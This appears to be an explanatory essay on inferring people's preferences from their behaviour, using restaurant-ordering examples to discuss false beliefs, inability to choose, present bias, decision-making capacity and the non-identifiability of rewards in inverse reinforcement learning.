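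A robot with correct information that the ground was stable would have concluded that the cautious participants enjoyed long walks. But the text also affected feedback in ways that the risk ratings didn't capture. By the study's estimates, the ratings account for a little over half of the text's effect on feedback for grass and a third for ice. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, or a single rating may have been too crude to measure what they believed. The study also randomized only which text people read, not how risky they then thought the ground was, so the evidence that belief affected feedback is weaker than the evidence that the text affected belief.

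Raters can be wrong about how well a machine performs, as well as about its surroundings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recruited 259 people to help improve a simulated self-driving car and analysed the answers of 138. One group began with a video of the car driving well, another with a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

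People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

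According to the paper, a rater should judge a machine that is still learning by the best it can become after training, which may be well short of perfect. If she misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ) under some simplifying assumptions. With γ at 0.9, a one-point misjudgement can therefore lead to a loss of up to ten points.

More accurate beliefs about the system usually helped in these simulations. In one with a cliff, a system that made random moves half the time scored −7.4 when the rater knew this and −8.5 when the rater expected no random moves. But when only a tenth of the moves were random, the system scored 1.5 when the rater knew this and 3.1 when the rater expected none. The paper advises researchers to tell raters about a system's known limits, or to show them its latest behaviour during training.

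### Tell her what is in the dish

If a false belief explains a choice, the assistant should not change its estimate of the person's ranking. It should work out what she would choose if she knew the truth, and tell her the truth. For Nadia, this means replacing the 40% with zero, which raises the value of the mussels from −1 to 3. For Mara, real chicken is worth 0 and the curry is worth 2, so she would probably switch to the curry.

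A request based on a false belief can still help an assistant work out what the person wants. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), someone asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up and take the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so it lists what would be true if the plan worked as the person expects: there is tea, the leaves are good, and the ladder is beside the cupboard. The person's real goal must be somewhere in that list. The robot asks about the items it is unsure of and finds its own way to get the good leaves. An assistant could do the same with Mara's order and look for another restaurant that serves the soya dish.

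In this example, telling the diner that the mussels are safe works better than changing the order silently. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether a diner is like Nadia or like Oskar, and gives each an even chance. Serving the mussels without saying anything is worth 1 point on average. If the assistant says the mussels are safe and lets the diner choose, Nadia takes them and Oskar keeps his salad, for an average of 1.5 points. Telling Nadia also spares her from finding mussels on her plate while she still thinks they are dangerous, and it helps her the next time she orders without the assistant.

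Some errors aren't worth interrupting someone to correct. Nadia would be right to refuse the mussels at any risk above 30%, so if the true risk were 35%, correcting her estimate of 40% wouldn't change what she eats.

### When the assistant is wrong

The assistant may be the one with the false belief. Suppose its menu data is right 95% of the time about whether a dish contains meat, Mara is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is wrong about a third of the time, even though it is more reliable overall.

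The assistant's mistakes about the world can also distort its model of Mara's preferences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how a learner's errors about the world carry over into the rewards it infers. If the kitchen has gone back to soya and the assistant hasn't noticed, it may conclude that Mara has started to like meat. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more reassuring about small errors. It simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and a learner that wrongly assumed they knew the odds. When the false belief hardly changed what people did, the inferred rewards were only slightly wrong.

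An assistant should therefore give its source and let the person judge it. For example, it could say, "The restaurant's menu, updated on Tuesday, lists this as real chicken." It should be surer before it calls something safe than before it warns of a danger. If it wrongly reassures Nadia and she falls ill, she ends up at 3 − 10 = −7, whereas she misses 3 points if it wrongly warns her off a safe dish.

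### Facts, values and what telling does

Some apparent beliefs are partly value judgements. Mara says that factory farming is cruel. The assistant could look up how many birds share a shed, but it couldn't tell from that number alone whether keeping them that way is cruel. Calling something "too dangerous" also combines an estimate of the risk with a view on how much risk is acceptable.

The same difficulty arises with money. Beshears and colleagues describe funds that all track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but whose fees differ by a factor of about ten, a gap that extra services don't explain. An investor who expects the expensive fund to earn more is probably mistaken. Another investor may pay more just because they like a familiar name, and Beshears and colleagues are unsure how much weight that preference deserves. They also doubt that impatience always deserves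 respect. People's saving implies that they discount the future by about 5% a year, while the Stern report on climate change argued for 0.1% on ethical grounds. An assistant can correct a household's forecast of its medical bills, but it can't use the forecast to determine how much the household ought to care about those bills.

One way to separate the two is to ask what would change the person's mind. If Nadia would eat the mussels after a clean inspection report, her objection is about facts. The test can fail because people sometimes hold on to factual beliefs against the evidence. Beshears and colleagues report that workers at other firms barely reduced their holdings of their own employers' stock after the Enron and WorldCom bankruptcies ruined the retirement savings of many of those companies' employees. Shaheen and colleagues note that people who avoid a supposed danger may never see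 that it is harmless.

Information can change what a person wants as well as correct what she believes. When the assistant replaced Nadia's 40% with zero, it assumed she would still value the mussels at 3. Suppose it reassures her by explaining, accurately, that the kitchen boils them alive. She now believes they are safe but no longer wants them. If she cares about how animals die, her new preference is informed, and the assistant had the wrong value for the dish. If the description only disgusted her for the evening, it's less clear that she is better informed in any way that matters.

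An assistant can steer someone without lying by choosing which truths to mention. Beshears and colleagues, who give extra weight to the choices of educated consumers, warn that some "education" is little more than marketing or brainwashing. The assistant can limit its influence by telling Nadia only the fact her choice seemed to depend on, and saving the rest for when she asks. If she hears that the mussels are safe and still wants the salad, the assistant should order it, whether she distrusts the assistant or was more like Oskar all along.

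## Was the person unable to choose or act as they preferred?

Nadia only needed to hear that the mussels were safe. Information like that wouldn't help Mara, who isn't wrong about any of the dishes but is too tired after her night shift to search the menu for the aubergine.

Several steps lie between wanting a dish and getting it, and a person can get stuck at any of them. She has to take in the options, work out where each one leads, stick to her decision, and then carry it out or tell someone what it is. Each kind of failure can be brief or lasting:

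| Where she gets stuck | For a while | Lastingly |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the options | She is too tired to read the menu | Dementia makes any long menu too much |
| Planning ahead | She is in a hurry and thinks only about tonight | A brain injury limits how far ahead she can think |
| Sticking to a decision | A bad day breaks a resolution | An addiction breaks it every day |
| Carrying it out or communicating it | Her wrist is in plaster | A stroke leaves her unable to speak or point |

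If the failure is brief, the assistant can compare the affected choices with others. Mara's orders on rested evenings show what she picks when she can read the menu, so the assistant can set the night-shift orders aside. A lasting failure affects every new order, so her choices from before it began may be the best evidence of what she likes, though her tastes may have changed since.

### Fourteen funds and a form

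The best figures on hard decisions come from retirement saving. At the four companies that Beshears and colleagues describe, 25–43% of new employees participated in the savings plan when they had to opt in, compared with 86–96% when they were enrolled automatically. At three of the four, employees who stayed out gave up large employer contributions as well as tax benefits.

Employees who take the trouble to join or leave the plan presumably want to. If employees hired before and after the switch were alike, 25–43% wanted to be in the plan and 4–14% wanted to be out. The other 50–67%, depending on the company, followed whichever default applied, so their enrolment is almost no evidence of whether they wanted to save.

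One way to learn what people who stay with a default prefer is to remove the default. Beshears and colleagues describe a savings scheme that required workers to say yes or no to enrolling by a deadline. Enrolment fell between the opt-in and automatic enrolment rates but closer to the automatic one, which suggests that many people who would have stayed out by default leaned towards saving once they had to decide.

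Making the decision easier also raises participation. At two firms, employees who hadn't joined the plan were offered a single preselected contribution rate and mix of investments. Participation rose by 10–22 percentage points, although all the other options remained available. Some employees may have taken the package as advice, so saved effort may not explain the whole gain. The number of funds seems to be only part of the difficulty. An average plan offered 14 funds, and each additional ten went with a fall in participation of only 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

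Someone who has difficulty evaluating an option can also seem to prefer safety. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models a person who can properly value an option only if it has no more than a certain number of different outcomes. If the person is cautious, they value a more complicated option as if it were the best simple one that never turns out better than it. Imagine that a chef's surprise menu has equal chances of being worth 0, 6 or 9 to Mara, depending on what the market has, so its average value is 5. If she can handle only two outcomes, she treats the 9 as another 6, which lowers the average to 4, and she orders a curry worth 4.5 instead.

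An assistant would probably conclude that she dislikes gambling. In Valenzuela-Stookey's theory, such people also save more than fully rational people and keep more of their savings in safe assets. So difficulty could make one person look thrifty and another, faced with a hard enrolment form, look careless about the future. The theory starts from axioms about choice and doesn't measure how many people behave this way.

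Practice can remove some of the difficulty. Beshears and colleagues cite research in which new credit card holders paid five times as much in fees as those with at least four years' experience. Paying a fee cut a person's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. So card holders' later choices are better evidence of what they want, but most people choose a pension too rarely to get the same practice.

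For Mara, the correction is a shortlist of perhaps five dishes, with the full menu one tap away. But the assistant has to choose those dishes using the model that her order contradicted. If her tastes have changed, five vegetarian dishes will hide the change, so the list should include at least one dish that the model wouldn't have picked.

### Tonight's dinner and tomorrow's

Mara might understand every dish on the menu and still not think far enough ahead. She has £30 for two dinners. An expensive dish is worth 5 to her tonight but leaves only enough for a sandwich tomorrow, worth 1. A cheaper dish is worth 3 tonight and leaves enough for something worth 4. The cheaper dish gives her 7 in total and the expensive one 6, but if she thinks only about tonight, she will compare 5 with 3 and choose the expensive one.

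An assistant that assumes she planned both evenings will infer that tomorrow's better dinner is worth at most 2 points more to her than the sandwich, when the real difference is 3. She could correct her own mistake if the app showed her, before she ordered, how much she would have left to spend.

Most inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption, treating people as if they added up rewards over the whole future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, instead use a set of planners that share the same rewards but count them over different numbers of steps. Each planner uses a learned estimate of what will follow beyond its limit. Another part of the model weights the planners according to the current situation. The model can therefore represent a person who plans further ahead in some situations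 than in others, as earlier experiments suggest people do. Time pressure, for example, can make people plan less far ahead.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on data from two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The figures show how often the action that each model considered most likely was the one the person took, in episodes that the researchers had kept out of training:

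| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plans over the whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Plans to one fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixes depths, with the same mix throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixes depths according to the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copies people's actions without inferring rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modeling people's foresight as limited clearly improves the predictions, and letting it vary with the situation improves them further. But accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has identified what people want, since the most accurate model, in the bottom row, doesn't represent what people want.

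The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions did. The rewards from the new model and the standard one correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better for crossing, and about equally well for overtaking. So on these tasks, the standard model was more wrong about how people act than about what they value. The result could differ for choices with consequences years away.

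Kim and colleagues also did not measure how far ahead anyone looked. When a vehicle was near, their model shifted towards shallower planning on the crossing task and deeper planning on the highway. The size of the highway shift varied considerably between training runs. The researchers call the inferred depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting the same people under time pressure.

### Lentils on Sunday, chicken on Friday

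On Sunday, Mara plans to cook a large pot of lentils on Friday evening and eat them over the weekend. On Friday she orders chicken instead. She understands both options and thinks about the weekend, but she doesn't stick to her decision.

*Present bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. In a common model, a person multiplies costs and benefits at times 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on by

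1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is ordinary discounting, which reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. β reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. Beshears and colleagues work through a case in which β is 1/2, δ is 1, and an effort that costs 4 brings a benefit of 6 one period later. If the effort is cooking and the benefit is a weekend of lentils, Mara values the plan like this:

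On Sunday: −(1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 6) = +1

On Friday: −4 + (1/2 × 6) = −1

The lentils and the washing-up are the same in both lines. On Sunday, Mara would agree to a binding plan, but if the plan isn't binding, she breaks it on Friday. Beshears and colleagues conclude that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and that economists need a further moral assumption to say which set reflects her interests.

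One such assumption is that β is a mistake. A researcher can estimate β along with the person's tastes and then leave it out, which makes the cooking worth 6 − 4 = 2. That may be unfair to Mara on Friday, when she has to do the work. On Sunday she could only guess how tired she would be. If the effort of cooking after a long Friday is really 7, ordering in was the right decision, and her plan was based on a bad forecast.

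It also matters whether Mara expects the lapse. Economists call people who foresee their lapses "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". On Sunday, a sophisticated Mara would give up as much as 1 point for something that made her cook on Friday. A naive Mara wouldn't give up anything, because she is sure she will cook anyway. Both order chicken on Friday, although they may take different routes home if there is a temptation along the way.

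Foresight also limits how long people put things off. Take a pension form that costs 4 points of effort to fill in, while each day outside the plan loses 0.1. With β at 1/2, doing it tomorrow seems to cost 1/2 × 4.1 = 2.05 points, against 4 for doing it today. A naive person therefore leaves it until tomorrow, makes the same comparison the next day, and can go on like that for years. A sophisticated person knows that she may not do it tomorrow either. She compares today's 4 points with

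1/2 × (4 + 0.1 × days of delay)

and fills in the form today if she would otherwise leave it for more than 40 days. The employees who planned to save more within two months, and almost never did, look naive by this standard. But some of them may simply have forgotten.

If Mara forgot that she had planned to cook, a reminder is enough. If she is present-biased, a reminder on Friday evening leaves the sum at −1. The assistant can help more by reducing the effort. If the vegetables are already chopped, the effort of cooking might be 2.5 instead of 4, which raises the sum to +0.5 even on Friday. The assistant could also ask her on Thursday to decide what to have for dinner on Friday, while both the effort and the meal are still in the future.

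Mara could go further and make a commitment on Sunday by telling the assistant not to accept any Friday orders until nine in the evening. A naive Mara won't see the point, so the assistant could first show her that she planned to cook on the last eight Fridays and did so once. Her mistake is partly a false belief about herself, which the record corrects. The commitment should expire after a week, and she should be able to cancel it with an hour's notice, in case her preferences change.

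### A wrist in plaster

Sometimes a person knows what they want but can't act on it. If Mara breaks her wrist, she may order sandwiches for six weeks because she can't cut up anything else. An assistant that learns from those orders will conclude that she likes sandwiches. It could instead ask the kitchen to slice other dishes, such as aubergine, so that she can eat them.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe a more lasting case, in which an older person in early cognitive decline finds it harder to plan meals, stay within a budget and avoid buying the same things twice. An AI system could draw up a meal plan, check what is in the cupboard and help with the steps of cooking. London and Heidari count this as real assistance because it lets the person keep living as they want. They also point out that anyone who depends on a system for something so important is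 vulnerable to its faults. If the assistant's planning fails one week, someone who has stopped planning for themselves may not eat properly.

What a person can do depends on their body, equipment and surroundings. A woman with a tremor may be able to order by voice but not on a small touch screen. If an app accepts only taps, her orders will partly reflect which buttons she can hit. Before the assistant treats someone as unable to communicate, it should try speech, larger buttons or questions they can answer by blinking.

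### What doctors check

Hospitals need a more formal test, because a doctor has to know whether to accept a patient's refusal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains, nearly all theorists agree that a patient needs four abilities:

- *Understanding* is a basic grasp of the relevant facts.
- *Appreciation* means believing that those facts apply to oneself. An elderly woman with gangrene can repeat what her surgeons told her but talks about what she will do once her feet have healed, so she may lack it.
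- *Reasoning* covers weighing risks and benefits and working out consequences. Theorists leave the standard vague on purpose, because a strict one would disqualify most people.
- *Expressing a choice* can fail even when the other three are intact, as it does in some people after a stroke.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, uses a similar list. Under the Act, a person can't make a decision if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough. The cause must also be a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. This legal test is far narrower than the everyday inability that makes someone accept a preselected dish, and a person who finds pension forms tedious still has the legal right to decide.

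Doctors once judged patients' capacity with general tests, such as counting back from 100 in sevens. They now assess capacity for one decision at a time, because some decisions are harder than others. Someone who can't compare two operations may have no trouble choosing lunch. A person's ability can also change with time and setting. A patient confused by medication at noon may be clear-headed by four, and a person with moderate dementia may cope at home but not in an unfamiliar ward. Doctors should therefore assess people under the most favourable conditions, to give them the best chance of deciding for themselves.

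An assistant should therefore consider whether Mara could make this decision now and whether she could make it tomorrow morning, rather than store a single label such as "incapable" in her profile.

Theorists dispute whether higher stakes should raise the level of ability a person needs to make their own decision. Some think that a patient may need more ability to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it, because a mistaken refusal does more harm. Critics answer that ability doesn't depend on consequences. A cook who gets nine omelettes in ten right is no less skilled when making one for a cookery school's entrance exam. Both sides have a point, since the exam doesn't change the cook's skill but does make a one-in-ten chance of failure harder to accept.

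### Three in the morning

A person can have all four abilities and still make a choice she would reverse within hours. In *Decisional Capacity After Dark*, Appel (2023) imagines a widow who arrives at a hospital with severe chest pain at 3 am on a Sunday. She worries aloud about who will feed her cat, and a nursing aide tells her she has more important things to think about. Offended, she refuses all tests and demands to leave. She knows she could die, and she would probably pass the standard assessment.

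That assessment does check whether the patient's choice is consistent, but she may only have to give the same answer a few minutes later. Appel thinks that when the danger is serious and seems far out of proportion to the reason for leaving, doctors may be justified in keeping such a patient overnight and asking her again. He would let her go at once if a neighbour confirmed that she had always put the cat before her own life. He would also let her go if she objected to treatment on religious grounds or was already dying of something else, because a few more hours would probably not change her mind.

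Delay also harms the patient, who suffers from the confinement, may avoid doctors afterwards, and reaches the next hospital later if she really meant to go there. Appel also warns of racial bias in such assessments. His case is invented, and he gives no figures for how many patients change their minds by morning.

When little is at stake, as with dinner, Appel would defer to what the patient wants at that moment. He might not if Mara told her assistant at 3 am to cash in her pension. The assistant could queue the request, tell her it has done so, and ask her again after breakfast.

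If a person won't regain the ability to choose, the assistant needs to find someone else with the authority to decide. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, that can be an attorney whom the person named while they still had capacity, or a deputy appointed by a court. An assistant shouldn't take on that role just because it manages the account. It can encourage Mara to name someone while she is well. Her current wishes still count even after she loses capacity, but how a substitute should weigh them against her earlier ones is a separate problem.

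### When may the assistant overrule her?

Incapacity is an easy explanation to misuse. An assistant that can blame tiredness for any unexpected order never has to revise its model, and it can override Mara while claiming to serve her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors often used to assume that patients lacked capacity whenever they refused a treatment that the doctor thought was good for them.

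The usual remedy is to judge how a person decides and ignore the decision itself. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion because of her religion is reasoning well from her own values, even if her doctors don't share them. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* likewise presumes that people have capacity and doesn't treat an unwise decision alone as proof that they lack it.

The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert disagree. They discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it has helped her before and nothing else works. Her refusal fits what she now cares about most, so she passes a test of her reasoning. Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, because most reasonable people would consider the choice irrational. Their critics reply that people with unusual values need protection from the majority's idea of what is reasonable.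 That danger seems greater with an assistant, which could apply the same idea of reasonableness to everyone it serves.

Judging how someone made a choice is harder for an assistant than for a doctor, who can talk to the patient. The assistant became suspicious because of *what* Mara ordered, which is the kind of evidence doctors have learned to distrust. An odd order alone is not a good reason to call her incapable. The assistant needs separate signs of how she chose, for example that she ordered at seven in the morning after a night shift, spent four seconds on the menu and took the preselected dish.

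Even a sound diagnosis doesn't justify switching the dish. Suppose the aubergine is worth 3 points more to Mara than the chicken if she was too tired to choose, and 3 points less if she meant to order chicken, in which case overruling her costs her a further 5. If p is the probability that she was too tired, switching silently beats doing as she says only when

3p > 8(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 73%. But the assistant can also ask, "Chicken, or the aubergine?" If the question costs her 0.2 points of annoyance and she is awake enough to answer it, asking is better than obeying whenever p is above about 7%, and better than switching unless p is above 97.5%.

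The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* follows a similar order. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. The Act's official notes suggest, for example, making sure the person is somewhere comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. According to the summary of the Act in Derbyshire County Council's *Mental capacity*, anyone who then acts for the person must consider whether a less restrictive way would work as well.

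Caution can go too far in the other direction. It is also a moral failure to leave a decision to someone who can't make it, and some help has to come before anyone asks for it. London and Heidari discuss a passenger who is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend grabs his hand and pulls him off. They think that interfering with a competent adult like this is justified only if:

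- the helper knows what the person would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly;
- the person is unaware of some fact that would change their choice;
- there is no way to tell them in time;
- the interference does no more harm than the mistake would.

The friend on the platform meets all four conditions, though he wouldn't if he had stopped the whole train or injured the passenger. Silently replacing the night-shift chicken fails the third condition, because the assistant has time to ask. Replacing Friday's chicken also fails the second, because Mara knows about the lentils and would rather not cook them. Unless she told the assistant on Sunday to hold her to the plan, it should order the chicken.

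## Can behaviour alone identify the cause?

The assistant knew about Mara's night shift and saw that she spent four seconds on the menu, so it suspected that she was too tired to choose. With only a record of someone's behaviour, however long, it could not tell some explanations apart, such as Nadia's fear of the mussels and Oskar's dislike of them. A theorem shows that such cases are not rare accidents.

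### The market and the stew

A person's choices don't fully reveal what she wants, even if she makes no mistakes. Researchers have known this since Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding ten points to every dish's score or doubling every score doesn't change Mara's ranking. But a score of zero for everything also fits her behaviour, because it makes every dish she could order equally good.

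A subtler ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. On Sundays Mara can go to the market for vegetables, and on Mondays she can cook them in a stew. Here are two accounts of what she gets out of it:

| | Market trip | Stew | Takeaway while the vegetables rot | Staying at home, then a takeaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She puts up with the market for the stew | −2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| She enjoys the market and hates waste | 3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

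Shopping and cooking is worth 3 points in total under both accounts. Shopping and then ordering a takeaway is worth −2 under both, and staying at home is worth 0. The accounts therefore predict the same behaviour every week. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general recipe. Take any reward r for doing a in situation s, choose any function h of the situation, and compute

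r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of h over the next situation) − h(s)

where γ is the weight on later rewards. The new reward predicts exactly the same choices as the old one. In the table, γ is 1 and h is 5 when there are fresh vegetables in the fridge and 0 otherwise.

The two accounts predict different behaviour when Mara's circumstances change. Suppose a greengrocer starts leaving free vegetables on her doorstep every Sunday. If she only put up with the market to get vegetables for her stew, she will now stay at home, but if she enjoyed the market, she will keep going. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a rational person in two environments that work differently enough identifies her rewards up to a constant. An assistant can therefore resolve this ambiguity by observing Mara in more environments.

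### Four Maras with the same orders

That cure depends on knowing that she is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Their argument goes like this:

1. The person has a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation.
2. Her planner p turns R into a policy π, which is what she does in each situation. In symbols, p(R) = π.
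3. The observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously let it know π completely, so it can already predict everything she will ever do.
4. Any pair of a planner and a reward that produces π fits the observations perfectly. The observer has to find the right pair among them.

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Mara's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any account of what she wants.

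Even if that planner looks like a cheat, others that fit the same behaviour look more reasonable. Suppose Mara orders the aubergine when she is rested but, after a night shift, accepts whatever the app has preselected. The first row below is the explanation most people would give. The other three rows apply Armstrong and Mindermann's counterexamples to her choices.

| What Mara wants | How she chooses | What to send after a night shift |
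|---|---|---|
| The aubergine, every time | Well when rested, but she takes the preselected dish when tired | The aubergine |
| Whatever she orders (1 point for that dish, 0 for the rest) | Perfectly | The preselected dish |
| Anything except what she orders (−1 for that dish, 0 for the rest) | As badly as possible | Any other dish |
| Nothing (every dish scores 0) | By fixed habit | It makes no difference |

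All four rows predict every one of her orders. The third does so because its two reversals cancel out. Someone who always picks the worst option on a reversed scale picks the same dish as someone who always picks the best option on the original scale. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in the first row also leaves its predictions unchanged. Mara would then loathe aubergine, and her planner would work against her on rested evenings and err in her favour on tired ones.

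Since the rows lead to different dinners, the assistant can't ignore the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues: whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose. Suppose there are two dishes, one worth 1 point to Mara and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. Sending the wrong one leaves her 2 points worse off than sending the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 point worse off on average, and no other method has a better worst case unless the assistant assumes something about how Mara chooses.

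### Watching her in more places

The free vegetables separated the two accounts in which Mara is rational, but they can't separate a rational Mara from one who always does what is worst for her. Suppose she stays at home once the deliveries start, as someone who wanted only the stew would. We can explain this equally well if we reverse the scores, so that the market is worth 2 and the stew −5, and assume that she always chooses the worst plan. Before the deliveries, that plan was to shop and cook, for a total of −3. Afterwards it is to stay at home and cook, for −5. The reversed account therefore predicts the same change of habit, and it will agree with the original in every other environment too.

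The theorem already accounts for this, because π covers every situation. A new observation reveals only another part of π, and the fitted reward, its reverse and the fixed habit can all be made to fit that part.

Watching for longer doesn't help either. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, a "situation" can include everything that has happened so far, so a Tuesday in March after two years of lentils is just another situation. If Mara's orders change in February, they fit both an account in which her tastes changed and one in which her tastes stayed the same but her planner began to fail.

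### The shortest explanation

Most people would dismiss the three odd Maras as contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. The standard way to make that preference exact is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. An observer can then halve an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

Surprisingly, this favours the odd accounts of Mara. Running her planner on her reward reproduces her behaviour, so no complete account of the two can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The odd accounts are barely longer than that. Given a program that predicts Mara's orders, they need only a line or two more to say "she scores a point for whatever this program outputs" and "she picks the option with the highest score". The sensible account must also specify which of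 her orders were mistakes and how bad each mistake was.

If that takes 20 bits more than the odd accounts need, the sensible account starts out about a million times less probable. Her orders can never change that ratio, because all the accounts fit them equally well. Reversing the sensible account adds only the few bits needed for two minus signs, so the preference for simplicity barely distinguishes a Mara who loves aubergine from one who loathes it.

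Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd accounts are close to the shortest possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and their support is mostly informal. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper would need to include the size of that effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an opposing argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that no one has found a simple rule for separating wants from errors, despite thousands of years of interest in human rationality, which they treat as evidence but not proof that the task is difficult.

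The obvious repairs don't work:

- An observer could count a program's running time as well as its length, but suitably written versions of the odd accounts also run quickly.
- It could limit the length of the reward alone, but "every dish scores 0" is as short as a reward can be.
- It could limit the planner alone, but "pick the highest score" is about as short as a planner can be.
- It could require the reward and the planner to be about equally long. That excludes the three odd Maras but admits mixtures, such as one who follows habit on weekdays and a fitted reward at weekends.

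Someone could also design the programming language so that the sensible account has the shortest code, but they would already need to know which account is sensible.

### What the proof leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only what follows from behaviour and simplicity alone. It does not make the four Maras equally believable or mean that inverse reinforcement learning fails in practice. They accept that current methods do well on many clearly specified problems.

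Behaviour alone leaves out evidence from inside the person's head. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and take his confidence to mean that he does. Her call is rational under either goal, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

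If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see how she decides whether to call. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. The reader would still have to trust that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and a human brain has no such labels.

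The best-known objection to the theorem is that people work out the reasons for each other's choices all the time. Mara's friends would agree at once that she was tired, not that she secretly loathes aubergine. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to her friends too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as acting sensibly. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes. They compare such assumptions to the few labelled examples that help a learning system make sense of many unlabelled ones, and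 they think that writing out the full list by hand would take far too much work.

This reply explains why people agree about Mara, but it doesn't show that they are right about her. If her friends share a mistaken view of vegetarians, they will all misread her in the same way.

An assistant may not have to assume much to identify the cause. Suppose it assumes only that Mara does better by her own standards than she would by ordering at random. This rules out the possibilities that she always picks the worst dish and that she wants nothing, but she might still want whatever she orders. Now suppose the app preselects a different dish each night, and the assistant also assumes that preselecting a dish doesn't make it taste any better to her. Her habit of accepting it must then come from how she chooses, not from what she likes. Both assumptions are plausible, but her orders alone can't confirm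 either, however many she places.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then worked backwards through the network from her behaviour to her rewards. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and they also either supplied the rewards for some tasks or assumed that the person was close to optimal.

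The people were simulated and moved around 14-by-14 grids, with a reward or a penalty on seven of the squares in each. One kind planned perfectly. Two gave too much weight to nearby rewards, but only one of them foresaw its own lapses. A fourth could plan only a few steps ahead. The fifth was overconfident that a step would take it where it meant to go, and the sixth was underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

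The learner always saw 8,000 demonstrations. When it knew some of the rewards, it used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When it knew none, it first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. To score the inferred rewards, Shah and colleagues planned perfectly for them and measured how much of the available true reward this collected:

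| What the learner had to go on | Share of the possible reward, averaged over the twelve kinds |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person makes random errors, as in the choice rule | 79.7% |
| Known rewards for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| No starting assumption about the planner | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than either of the usual assumptions, but only when the learner was given a starting assumption. The bottom row, where it had none, illustrates the theorem: the learner found a planner and rewards that together fitted the demonstrations but were almost useless as a guide to what the person wanted.

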